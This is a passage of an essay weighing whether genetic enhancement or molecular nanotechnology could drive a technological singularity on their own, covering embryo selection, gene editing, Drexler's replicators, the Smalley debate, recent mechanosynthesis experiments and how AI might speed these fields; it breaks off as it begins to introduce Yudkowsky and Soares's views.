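Iterated selection shortens the generations but not the feedback loop, because embryos cannot do research and the resulting children still have to grow up and go to university. Even if a laboratory used the method successfully in 2036, its first children would begin their research careers around 2061. A second round, using whatever they discovered, would produce its researchers in the late 2080s.

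On the other hand, a few rounds of enhancement might be enough if the gains are large. *SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's judgement in *Superintelligence* that genetic technologies might produce a population whose *average* member is more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. If he is right, one or two rounds could produce people who meet some definitions of superintelligence. That could count as a singularity if the term means the arrival of greater-than-human minds, even without runaway progress.

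### Editing embryos

*How to Make Superbabies* compares embryo selection to tossing many sets of coins and keeping the set with the most heads, and gene editing to turning the coins over by hand. Turning over 500 coins can produce far more heads than choosing among 500 sets, so the article argues that editing could increase IQ by much more than the 12 points it expects from selection. Bostrom also discusses a more modest idea, "spell-checking", in which geneticists would remove the many rare and mildly harmful mutations that everyone carries.

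Researchers would need to know which variants to change, and they can't rely on a polygenic score to find them. A score can work well even if it includes variants that would do nothing if changed but sit near ones that matter, because people usually inherit neighbouring pieces of DNA together. Researchers would also have to make hundreds of accurate changes in one cell, and the gene-editing tool CRISPR sometimes damages or removes large parts of a chromosome.

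The effects of genes also may not simply add up. Two variants that each help a little might do harm together. Defenders of gene editing reply that adding up separate effects predicts most of the genetic variation in height and intelligence quite well. This is true of the people geneticists have studied, who have a fairly ordinary mixture of helpful and harmful variants, but it is much less certain for someone with hundreds more helpful variants than anyone alive.

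One way around the practical difficulties is to edit stem cells, check the results, and grow only the successful cells into eggs or sperm. But this again depends on growing eggs or sperm in the laboratory. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, a survey by another advocate, discusses using the stem cells that produce sperm. That might work sooner, but it would be only half as powerful because it would change only the father's contribution. The cells also have to keep the chemical marks on their DNA that an embryo needs to develop normally.

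So far, scientists have edited only single genes in the human embryos that led to births. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Many countries forbid using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Since 2015, the US Congress has used budget laws to prevent the drug regulator from considering such trials.

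A child cannot consent to an experiment that will affect its whole life, so doctors would have strong reasons to change only a few genes at first and watch the results for years before trying more. This would make the cycle time longer than 25 years. A country that ignored these ethical concerns could go faster, but it would have less reliable evidence about which changes were safe to repeat.

### Editing adults

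Pearce's route avoids the long wait for children to grow up. He expects future "biohackers", people who experiment on their own biology, to improve their brains in a loop:

1. A person uses software and "narrow" AI to model possible changes to their genes.
2. They edit the genes in their own brain cells, starting with single genes and later changing hundreds.
3. The edits improve learning, or cause new brain cells to grow.
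4. The person, now more intelligent, designs better edits and better editing tools.

Pearce thinks only a few people would need to understand the genetics, because everyone else could use their tools. If each round took two years, ten rounds would take twenty. No other version of the biological loop has comparably short rounds. The gains would also go to trained researchers, who would not have to start again from infancy.

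Pearce's own example shows how complicated this could become. In 1999 Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better, but they were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person who copies the change, then alters a second gene to reduce the pain, and has to deal with the effects of that change too. The number of possible combinations soon becomes enormous. The experiment is also poor evidence that editing adults would work, because the mice carried the extra genes from the start of life. Many of the variants that affect human intelligence may act while the brain is forming, so changing them at thirty might have very little effect.

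Gene editing in living patients has made progress. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a dangerous metabolic disease using an editor developed for his particular mutation in about six months. But they needed to correct only one gene, and only in his liver, which easily takes up this kind of treatment from the blood. To raise an adult's intelligence, doctors might have to make hundreds of changes in billions of brain cells, and the brain's blood vessels keep most large molecules out.

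The loop would also need a way to find out which edits work. A simple trial would need about 14,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an edit that raises IQ by half a point. Testing the same people before and after the edit would reduce this number, but probably not below the thousands. A biohacker who tried the edit alone would learn almost nothing, because a person's test score can vary by several points from day to day. Edits with large effects would be easier to detect, but nobody has found a common variant with a large effect on normal intelligence.

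Pearce accepts that proper trials of genetic enhancement in adults would be difficult and could take decades, but he expects people to use computer simulation instead. No program today comes close to predicting how hundreds of genetic changes would affect a living brain. Pearce describes a "positive feedback loop of mutual enhancement" between people and AI, helped by brain implants and nanotechnology, so he is not really claiming that biotechnology could do it alone. If those other technologies advanced only at their present rate, the speed of his loop would depend on how soon they produced an adequate simulation.

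Drugs are quicker to test than gene edits, but they have not started a loop either. In their survey *Cognitive Enhancement*, Bostrom and Sandberg describe many of the methods then under study as highly experimental or small in effect. They predict that many will be less effective than their promoters claim, but think it unlikely that all will fail. A drug that improved concentration could be very useful to a geneticist without leading to a better drug.

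### The limits of a biological brain

In theory, genetic changes could greatly increase intelligence. If 10,000 coin flips determined a trait, with each head raising it slightly, the average person would have 5,000 heads, and the standard deviation would be 50. Someone with 10,000 heads would be 100 standard deviations above average, which for IQ would mean a score of 1,600.

That number is not credible. For comparison, a person 100 standard deviations taller than average would be about eight metres tall and could not stand up. Some genetic variants probably lower intelligence by disrupting normal brain function, and once geneticists have removed them all, there is nothing more to gain from them. Others may make the brain larger or increase its energy supply. Those could continue to help for longer, but the brain would then need more blood and more cooling, and a baby's head has to fit through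 the birth canal. Pearce suggests that biohackers could reshape the skull, but that would remove only one of these constraints.

In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom writes that the limits of machines "far exceed those of a biological cortex however far enhanced". Brain cells can fire at most a few hundred times a second, while the parts of a computer chip switch billions of times a second, and a computer can be much larger than a skull. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group as *SRG 4*, covers these reasons. Software is also much easier to copy and edit than a brain. A company can make a million copies of a trained AI system, but a brilliant geneticist's child still has to learn genetics from the beginning.

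This comparison does not settle whether biology could produce a singularity, because the limit of biological intelligence could be far below that of machines and still far above any living person. Bostrom's own remark about a population smarter than anyone in history implies as much. The limit would rule out a biological singularity only if it were too low for enhanced people to push progress beyond ordinary people's understanding or control, and nobody knows enough about the brain to say that it is.

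Vinge became less hopeful about biology over time. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) sets out four routes: AI, intelligence amplification, networks of computers and people, and "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors. Biology was one of his four routes in 1993 but is no longer a separate one. Under intelligence amplification, he says biological life has its virtues but "in this context, biological life doesn't have legs".

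He does not explain the remark in these notes, which were written for a talk. But he makes the related point that the human side of a network can never exceed a few billion people, while the machines have much more room to grow. He also liked the idea of a brain closely linked to computers, in which the computers supply processing power and the person supplies desires and goals. Most of the growth in ability would then come from computing, so this would not be biotechnology acting alone. *SRG 4* reports that Bostrom doubts brain-computer interfaces would produce superintelligence at all, partly because the speed at which information gets in and out of the brain is not its only bottleneck.

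### A small rise across many people

Even a modest rise in average IQ could greatly increase the number of exceptional people. About 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If the average rose by 5 points and the spread stayed the same, about 1 in 260 would, nearly three times as many. Shulman and Bostrom describe human ability as a major input to scientific progress, so such an increase could matter a good deal. Differences in ability also seem to matter near the top of the range. *SRG 4* cites research by Robertson and colleagues which found that test performance predicted differences in later careers even among students in the top 1 per cent for mathematical ability.

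The effect would depend on how many parents took part. If one child in ten gained 5 points, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about 18 per cent. Most children are conceived without IVF, which is expensive and often unpleasant, and few parents would choose it for an uncertain gain of a few points. Most people in the original studies had European ancestors, and the scores tend to predict less well for people of other ancestries. Until researchers collect better data, much of the world's population would gain less.

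Public opposition is another obstacle. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, surveys have found that 13 to 28 per cent of the public favour testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom reply that people were about as doubtful about IVF before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that approval then rose dramatically. The comparison is fair, but IVF gave infertile couples a child they could not otherwise have, while parents who can conceive naturally have much less to gain from embryo selection.

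If many parents did take part, the country would have a larger number of able researchers about 25 years later. They would probably speed up science, but that would not by itself be runaway progress. Education has already far more than tripled the number of trained researchers over the past century without causing runaway progress. The additional researchers also would not all work on genetics. Bostrom expects smarter people to make faster progress in computer science, so that machines overtake humans sooner. If so, biotechnology would have helped to start a singularity that AI then completed.

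## Can nanotechnology do it alone?

Biological improvement is slow mainly because children take decades to become researchers. Nanotechnology would not have this problem, because very small machines can move very fast and some proposed designs could copy themselves in minutes. The number of machines might therefore grow explosively, but nobody has yet built the first generation, and it is less clear what would make each generation better than the last.

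### Assemblers and nanofactories

The proposal goes back to Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler argues that technology depends on how people arrange atoms, and that they still handle atoms "in unruly herds". A chemist, for example, mixes trillions of molecules and relies on random collisions to bring the right ones together. Drexler proposed an assembler, a molecular machine that would position reactive molecules so that they bond only where the designer wants. Researchers call this "mechanosynthesis". Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, do something similar when they add amino acids one at a time in the order that the genes specify.

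*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Drexler's description of an assembler, which looks like a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring in fuel and molecules, and a device reads instructions from a molecular tape and moves the arm. Because the arm is about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, it could move about fifty million times as fast, so even a million movements a second would be slow for it.

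In a more technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler described factories that would fit on a desk. Tiny machines would join molecules into small parts, larger machines would join those into bigger parts, and so on. Freitas and Merkle quote his estimate that if every part consists of a thousand smaller ones, it takes only ten levels of assembly to get from molecules to a car. Such a factory could also build another factory. The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, considers *Nanosystems* Drexler's best book and thinks little in it is likely to be very wrong.

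### Thirty-six doublings in ten hours

Drexler allows a billion atoms for a complete replicator, including several arms, a tape reader and a simple computer. If it places a million atoms a second, it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. This is about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions. Ten hours is enough time for 36 rounds of copying. One machine working alone would make 36 copies, but the copies also make copies, so the total doubles every round:

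$$2^{36} \approx 69 \text{ billion}$$

Together, these machines would barely be visible. If they consist mainly of carbon, they weigh about 1.4 milligrams. Drexler adds that they would weigh a ton in less than a day, which is correct if nothing slows them down. The calculation continues in the table, on the assumption that building a kilogram of replicators releases 10 megajoules of heat, about a fifth as much as burning a kilogram of petrol.

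| Time | Doublings | Total mass | Heat released while making the next copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 1.4 milligrams | 0.01 watts |
| 18.3 hours | 66 | 1.5 tonnes | 15 megawatts |
| 24 hours | 86 | 1.5 million tonnes | 15 terawatts |
| 27.5 hours | 99 | 13 billion tonnes | 126,000 terawatts |

People now use about 20 terawatts of power on average. After a day, the replicators would be releasing heat at three-quarters of that rate, and a few hours later they would be releasing about as much as the Earth absorbs from the sun. They would have to slow down long before then.

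Replicators would probably run out of materials even sooner. Drexler says that they need materials, energy and instructions, and he places the ones in his example in a bottle of suitable chemicals. If the bottle held a kilogram of usable material, the replicators would use it all in about fifteen and a half hours. Replicators that took their carbon from the air would need all the carbon dioxide in about five million cubic metres of air to make one tonne of machines. A large mass of replicators would also have trouble getting supplies to its middle and heat out of it. If only the machines near the surface could copy themselves, the mass would grow with the cube of time at best, which is much slower than repeated doubling.

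The physicist Richard Jones writes in *The future of nanotechnology* that visions of "grey goo", replicators that devour the Earth, are "probably wide of the mark". The arithmetic shows that replicators could not do this in two days, but it does not rule out a slower spread.

Physical limits do not rule out a capability explosion. If a one-kilogram nanofactory could copy itself once a day, there would be about a million tonnes of factories after 30 days. Making the next copies would release about 120 gigawatts of heat, less than 1 per cent of the power people now use. Supplying the materials would be a huge job, but physically possible. The more basic uncertainty is whether anyone can build the first factory.

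### Smalley against Drexler

The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), thought that assemblers were physically impossible. He gave two reasons in *Scientific American* in September 2001. An assembler would need to hold many atoms at once to control a reaction, but its fingers would also be made of atoms and so would be too fat to fit around them. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to one and not come off. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes Smalley's conclusion that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

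Drexler answered with an open letter in 2003. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, presents it along with the three letters that followed. The argument went like this:

1. Drexler replied that assemblers need no such fingers. They would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms already hold on to one another. Enzymes and ribosomes manage without fingers too.
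2. Smalley answered that if assemblers work like enzymes, they need water. They could then make nothing that is unstable in water, and biology cannot make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or aluminium. If they work without water, they need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries". He also asked how an assembler would detect and correct its errors.
3. Drexler said that a nanofactory contains no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices bring the molecules together instead of a liquid, and this prevents most unwanted reactions because the wrong molecules never meet. He expected a million reactions a second, with errors as rare as in a computer's switches. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would choose different conditions or a different product.
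4. Smalley compared this to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. A reaction would occur, but usually not the intended one. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably must be very short, and still believed an assembler would need something like an enzyme in a liquid.

Drexler was right about the fingers, because none of his designs used them. Smalley's claim that precise chemistry needs a liquid was too strong, as recent experiments show. But his demand for a list of working reactions was reasonable, and Drexler answered it mostly with general principles. In 2003, both men had very few experiments they could have used to settle the matter.

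### The National Research Council review

*A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Research Council report requested by the US Congress, examined whether people could manufacture things by molecular self-assembly, in which molecules come together by themselves. It found that self-assembly already works for many materials and simple devices, but does not work well for very complex products because it has no way to correct errors. If a machine has a billion atoms, each with a one-in-a-million chance of ending up in the wrong place, it will have about a thousand errors on average and practically no chance of having none.

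The committee also considered factories like Drexler's, which would have to check and correct their work. It found them hard to judge because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. The theory used accepted science, but a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. The committee concluded that the range of reactions, speeds, error rates and efficiency such factories could eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments to test the ideas.

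The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets and to studies of space elevators. A rocket put a satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's study, but nobody has built a space elevator. Supporters of molecular manufacturing were fairly pleased. In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the Foresight Institute welcomed the call for experiments, though it acknowledged that some supporters might have wanted more.

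### Soft machines

In June 2008 Richard Jones raised a different objection in an article for *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. A post by the Foresight Institute quotes much of his argument. He thought the designers of assemblers had copied large machines too closely, though he did not think assemblers broke any law of physics. For something as small as a protein, water is as thick as molasses, molecules constantly bombard every part, and surfaces that come close together tend to stick. Rigid gears could clog or jam in these conditions, but proteins work well because they are soft and use the random motion to change shape and join together. Jones therefore expected advanced nanotechnology to look more like biology than like clockwork. If rigid machines worked only in a cold vacuum, he wrote, their economic importance would be "virtually nil".

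Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, replied that several of the problems Richard Jones had raised were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Jones responded on his website, in *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*, that he thought this particular vision of nanobots was flawed, but that medicine could benefit enormously from nanotechnology.

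His remark about the cold vacuum applies better to machines that work inside the human body than to factories. A factory can keep its machinery in a vacuum and sell products that work outside it, as chip makers already do for some steps. Drexler's replicator also built things in a sealed vacuum chamber while floating in a liquid. But a replicator that has to take in materials from dirty surroundings would face all the difficulties Richard Jones describes.

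If soft machines are the better approach, nanotechnology becomes hard to separate from biotechnology. The National Research Council had already noticed that the line between them was blurring. A bacterial ribosome, which consists of RNA and about 55 different proteins, can assemble itself in a test tube. Engineers had modified a rotating protein motor so that adding zinc stopped it and removing the zinc restarted it. Other researchers had made enzymes work outside their normal conditions and added artificial amino acids to proteins. A soft replicator would probably be a heavily redesigned cell, which could be called either nanotechnology or biotechnology, and the choice would be mostly one of naming.

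Bacteria are, in one sense, self-copying nanotechnology, and they have existed for billions of years. They copy themselves about as fast as Drexler's replicator would. They show that molecular replicators are possible, but also that fast copying alone does not lead to runaway progress.

### What laboratories can build

Work on the rigid approach nearly stopped for a time. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical history, describes how Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s to develop an assembler directly. In the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, Richard Jones says that, as far as he can tell, progress stopped around 2008. But since December 2025, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has published the best evidence so far that mechanosynthesis works. Freitas and Merkle are among the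 many co-authors.

Physicists have moved single atoms with scanning tunnelling microscopes since 1990. Such a microscope brings a sharp tip close to a surface and measures the electric current that jumps across the gap. It can also move atoms, but researchers usually don't know how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, so they cannot control reactions between the tip and the surface very well. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, get around this by making the tip a flat piece of silicon crystal and standing tall, three-legged molecules on the surface opposite. Each molecule serves as a fine probe for viewing the silicon and as a tool that reacts with it. The procedure is as follows:

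1. The researchers use a voltage to remove an iodine atom from the top of a molecule, which leaves a reactive end.
2. They line this end up with a chosen place on the silicon and turn the voltage off.
3. They push the two together and pull them apart, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper each time and taking an image after each attempt, until something changes.
4. They move to a fresh molecule, check the result and make the next change.

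The company first used this method to remove single hydrogen atoms, and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes the next step, placing pairs of carbon atoms on prepared spots at −269 °C, which succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts. The researchers arranged nine pairs, or 18 atoms, in an X. They also added second pairs to some of the first to make four-atom chains. One eight-atom pattern took four steps, with success rates between 84 and 97 per cent. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing all four steps without a mistake.

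Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found the same molecule much less reliable on bare silicon. In 197 attempts, it left its carbon behind 107 times, and in many others it pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers then replaced one germanium atom in the molecule with carbon and shortened its legs. The new molecule removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the less extreme temperature of −196 °C. They used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence. They could also pick up stray silicon atoms, which they call a preliminary form of error correction.

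These reactions used no liquid, enzyme or set of fingers, so Smalley was wrong to think that precise chemistry requires them. His short list is still a problem, because the company has demonstrated only a few reactions. For the first molecule, it was also hard to predict which of two competing bonds would break, because calculations put their strengths within about 1 per cent of each other. If designers often need experiments to find out what a reaction will do, they will not be able to develop nanofactories quickly on a computer.

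*Nanomedicine, Volume I*, an earlier book by Freitas, predicted that the first simple assembler would almost certainly be a large device, perhaps a modified scanning-probe microscope. The company's equipment fits that description quite well, but it is far from copying itself. Drexler's replicator has a billion atoms, about 55 million times as many as the carbon X. Even if the microscope could place a pair of carbon atoms every minute without errors, placing a billion would take about 950 years. Chemists also have to make the molecular tools by ordinary methods, and each tool donates its carbon only once. So far, this technology contributes almost nothing to its own improvement.

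### Would a nanofactory improve itself?

Even if someone built a nanofactory that could copy itself, people would still have to design its products and its successors, because copying does not improve a design. Without better designers, the result might be a capability explosion, or Vinge's glut of riches, but not an intelligence explosion.

Nanotechnology's main weakness would be its returns to research, since copying alone produces only exponential growth. Drexler expected assemblers to make new tools for themselves, and those tools might help engineers build better assemblers. But most of the work of improvement is design, and nanofactories would speed up only making and testing. If a nanofactory instantly finished the ten-day experiment in the earlier example of a 100-day research round, the other 90 days would remain, so research would go only 1.1 times as fast. A nanofactory would help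 more in fields where building equipment takes most of the time, but thinking would then limit the speed of research.

Replicators might also improve without designers, through random changes and natural selection. But Drexler's replicators would reproduce about as fast as bacteria, and natural selection took billions of years to get from microbes to human minds. Engineers could speed this up by choosing the changes and the tests, but the improvement would then depend on designers again.

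The best argument that nanotechnology alone could produce a singularity is that it could shorten the time needed to build and test a design. Engineers who could build and test a prototype in an afternoon would learn much faster than those who wait months for a new chip or decades for a child to grow up. The main limit on their progress would then be the time needed to think of the next prototype.

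Some of the limits are fairly close. Once a factory can put every atom exactly where its designers want it, it cannot become more precise. It could work faster, but the atoms in its parts vibrate only about ten trillion times a second, so its speed could double at most about 23 times from Drexler's rate of a million operations a second for each arm. Friction and heat would stop the increase well before that. There would be much more room to invent new products, but that again depends on the designers.

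Nanofactories might come closer than AI to a closed loop on the physical side. A factory that could make its own parts, its own solar panels and the next factory would need little from other industries except raw materials, while AI software needs chips that it cannot make. But nanofactories cannot supply their own thinking, as AI can, at least in principle. If human designers improve only at their present rate, nanofactories do not have a closed loop that can accelerate for long.

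### Cheap computing

Nanotechnology could still lead to superintelligence by making computing power extremely cheap. The Foresight Institute gives a "billion-CPU laptop computer" as an example of what a desktop nanofactory might produce. If each processor did a billion calculations a second, ten thousand of these laptops could do 10²⁹ calculations in about four months. Davidson and colleagues assume that training the first AI as good as the best human experts would take about that many calculations. With nanofactories, ten thousand laptops might cost very little.

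However, the laptops would need the right software. If AI researchers already had a method that worked and lacked only computing power, nanotechnology could set off an intelligence explosion. If they had no such method, cheap computing would help them search for one by trying many more ideas, but the missing discovery would be about AI. Either way, the loop would depend on AI, because nanofactories would make computers to run AI systems, which would design better nanofactories. Nanotechnology might start this process alone, but it would need AI to keep it going.

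Nanotechnology may also arrive too late to start a singularity. According to an estimate quoted earlier, ordinary chip factories already double the world's AI computing capacity every seven months. If this continued, capacity would grow a thousandfold in less than six years. For nanotechnology to cause an AI runaway, the chip industry would have to slow down a lot or nanofactories would have to arrive very soon.

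Automated design is harder to classify, because a program might design better pumps and gears for a nanofactory without being generally intelligent. In the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall recalls that *Engines of Creation* relied on such programs to design systems too complex for people to design. In the 1990s he had written one that designed a microprocessor from a list of the instructions the chip had to carry out. He notes that people once called such programs AI and later called them design automation. By the later label, a nanofactory that used ordinary design software would still count as nanotechnology alone. But to sustain a runaway, the software would have to keep inventing new kinds of machines and better ways to design them, and most people would call that AI.

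### Hall's forecasts

Hall wrote his essays for the Foresight Institute in about 2009. In *Nanotech and AI* he guessed that "real AI" was about a decade away and "real nanotech" a decade after that, or roughly 2019 and 2029. In *Singularity, part 4*, he put nanotechnology later, probably in 2030 or even 2040. He thought a major, well-funded effort that tried many approaches at once might produce early laboratory prototypes within a decade, but he did not expect anyone to pay for one.

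He thought nanotechnology researchers had the advantage of knowing what they were trying to build, because they understood what a self-copying factory would look like. AI researchers lacked the equivalent knowledge of how to get a mind to extend itself. But he expected AI to attract more money as it became useful, and cheaper computers to let many more people experiment. He guessed that somebody would work out how to do this within ten years. In the 2020s, robots would then learn new tasks as people do, and by 2030 AI would be putting significant pressure on the economy.

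Hall was right about the order. AI has progressed quickly, largely for the reasons he gave, and his predictions of software assistants and self-driving cars have held up. Robots that learn any new task as easily as a person have been slower to arrive, and researchers still disagree about whether AI can extend itself without people. His dates for nanotechnology now look too early. The company in Ottawa is making progress, but going from 18 carbon atoms to a working nanofactory by 2030 would be astonishing, and even reaching that point by 2040 would require much faster progress than in the past.

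Hall also expected AI to do more for nanotechnology than the reverse, at least at first. His example was a space suit full of molecular machinery, like one Drexler had described. Making it work safely would take an enormous amount of engineering, and Hall thought that AI engineers, or people working with AI, could greatly shorten the time between the first nanomachines in a laboratory and usable products.

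## Would the first technology set off the others, and does the order matter?

A breakthrough in AI would probably speed up biology and nanotechnology, and a breakthrough in either of those might speed up AI. Some writers conclude that all the technologies will advance together, so no single one will cause a singularity. Others expect one technology to arrive first and lead to the others, and they disagree about which one people should want first.

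### Kurzweil's three revolutions

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) makes the best-known case that the technologies will advance together. Kurzweil expects overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in the first half of this century. He explains in a magazine article, *Reinventing humanity* (2006), that he uses "robotics" mainly to mean AI, with or without a body.

He attributes their progress to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. People use each generation of technology to make the next one. As a technology becomes better value, companies also spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil estimates that the power of information technologies doubles about every year and that the overall rate of innovation doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year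 2000. (Doubling exactly every ten years gives nearer 15,000, but the difference hardly matters to his argument.)

Kurzweil applies the law to biology and manufacturing because he thinks they are becoming information technologies. Geneticists can read and change DNA much as programmers read and change code, and a nanofactory would turn a design file into a solid object. In a Q&A about the book, Kurzweil points out that scientists took 14 years to sequence the HIV genome but only 31 days to sequence the SARS virus.

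He also explains how the revolutions would help one another. AI could solve the remaining design problems of molecular manufacturing. Nanotechnology could provide the computers that AI needs, and tiny robots could scan the brain from inside its blood vessels, closely enough for AI researchers to copy its methods. He compares the question of which comes first to the chicken and the egg. He guessed that nanotechnology would arrive in about 2025 and human-level AI in 2029.

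These dates provide a test of his theory. In the same answers, he predicted that biotechnology would be able to overcome most major diseases in the 2010s and that nanotechnology would mature in the 2020s. His AI forecast looks much better now than it did to most people in 2005, but the other two were badly wrong. Cancer and heart disease still kill millions of people a year, and molecular manufacturing has got only as far as placing 18 carbon atoms. If the three technologies followed one law, their progress should not have differed so much.

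### Roco and Bainbridge on convergence

Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), a report for the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce. It covers nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC). The report relies less on growth curves than Kurzweil does. It argues that the basic parts of all these fields, such as genes, transistors and the connections between brain cells, are between a few billionths and a few millionths of a metre across. Once scientists can measure and build at that scale, they can use the same tools and ideas in every field.

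The architectural researcher Rachel Armstrong calls this convergence "a new kind of singularity", meaning a tipping point beyond which predictions fail. She describes government-funded workshops where scientists from different fields devised joint projects, including a robot made from living cells, bacteria and electronics. In another example of convergence, researchers coated spider silk with carbon nanotubes to make a material that can detect the heart's electrical signals.

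These combinations are useful, but they are not feedback loops. A heart sensor made of spider silk does not help anybody make better nanotubes. Bringing the scientists together also required public money, which suggests that convergence is not automatic.

### Do different fields share a curve?

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann argues that believers in a singularity wrongly apply Moore's law to other fields. He says the law has held partly because the chip industry adopted it as a plan and spent enormous sums to keep up with it. Medicine has no such plan. A "lab on a chip" can make many more measurements from a drop of blood, but doctors already have more data than they can use. To benefit from the extra measurements, they would also need great advances in physiology and pathology.

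Drug development supports his argument. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 two decades later. Yet Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Evidently something other than reading genes was the slow step in developing drugs.

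Nordmann also suspects that joint projects weaken criticism. A physiologist who would attack an extravagant claim about physiology has to take an engineer's word about chips, and both want the project to be funded. Nordmann gives no evidence that this happened with NBIC, but the possibility is a good reason to be careful with forecasts that depend on several fields.

One of Nordmann's examples has held up less well. People using brain-computer interfaces could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts expected the devices to match the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that sending the bits took far more concentration than talking. In 2023 researchers at Stanford used implants and machine learning to turn a paralysed woman's attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute, about 40 per cent of the speed of normal conversation, though roughly a quarter of the words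 were wrong. The enthusiasts were too optimistic about the date, but researchers got around the obstacle, partly because AI had improved.

So one field can help another a great deal even if the two do not progress along the same curve. The amount of help varies by case, and the ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Spillover | How it works | Strength so far | Possible strength |
|---|---|---|---|
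| AI to biology | AI designs molecules, analyses data and plans experiments | Moderate | Strong, though experiments and trials still take time |
| AI to nanotechnology | AI designs machines and ways to build them | Weak | Very strong if design is the main obstacle |
| Nanotechnology to computing | Smaller parts make computers cheaper and faster | Strong in ordinary chip factories, none from nanofactories | Strong |
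| Enhanced people to AI | More able researchers work on AI | None | Moderate, after 25 years or more |
| Brain science to AI | AI researchers copy the brain's methods | Moderate in the past, weak now | Uncertain |

### AI and biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works faster than any person. He predicts that biologists could then make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10 years, which would be astonishing but is only about ten times the normal rate.

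Amodei argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries that give biologists new ways to measure or change living things. Small groups of researchers often make these discoveries, sometimes long after they become possible. For example, biologists first noticed CRISPR sequences in bacteria in the 1980s, but it took about 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool. He concludes that a much larger number of talented researchers would make such discoveries much sooner.

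He does not expect progress to be a hundred times as fast, because there are several things that intelligence cannot hurry:

- Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the one before.
- Even a brilliant scientist cannot work out some facts without more data.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow down the use of new discoveries.
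- Nobody can break the laws of physics.

Amodei thinks AI would find ways around many of these limits over time. For example, trials are often slow because the drugs barely work, so a much better drug might need a shorter trial. This is plausible for a drug that cures people quickly, but less so for one that slows ageing, since people would have to wait years to find out whether it worked. The tenfold figure is Amodei's guess, and he sells AI, although he trained as a biophysicist and gives reasons for it.

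AI has already made some parts of biology much faster. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used AI models trained on DNA to design complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had planned experiments for a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of one method of making proteins by 40 per cent. The second result is closer to a feedback loop because cheaper proteins reduce the cost of further experiments.

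Drugs are a harder test. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating a fatal lung disease and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on that target. The company had a candidate in only about 18 months, but it didn't publish the results of a 71-patient trial until June 2025, about six years after the project began. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. These results are encouraging, but the trial was small and the drug needed larger ones. Even if AI had found the candidate instantly, reaching this point would have taken about four and a half years. This does not refute Amodei, because he was writing about much more capable AI.

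### Would a superintelligence build its own molecular machines?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect AI to have a much larger effect on nanotechnology. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they suggest how a superintelligence could begin without any nanofactories:

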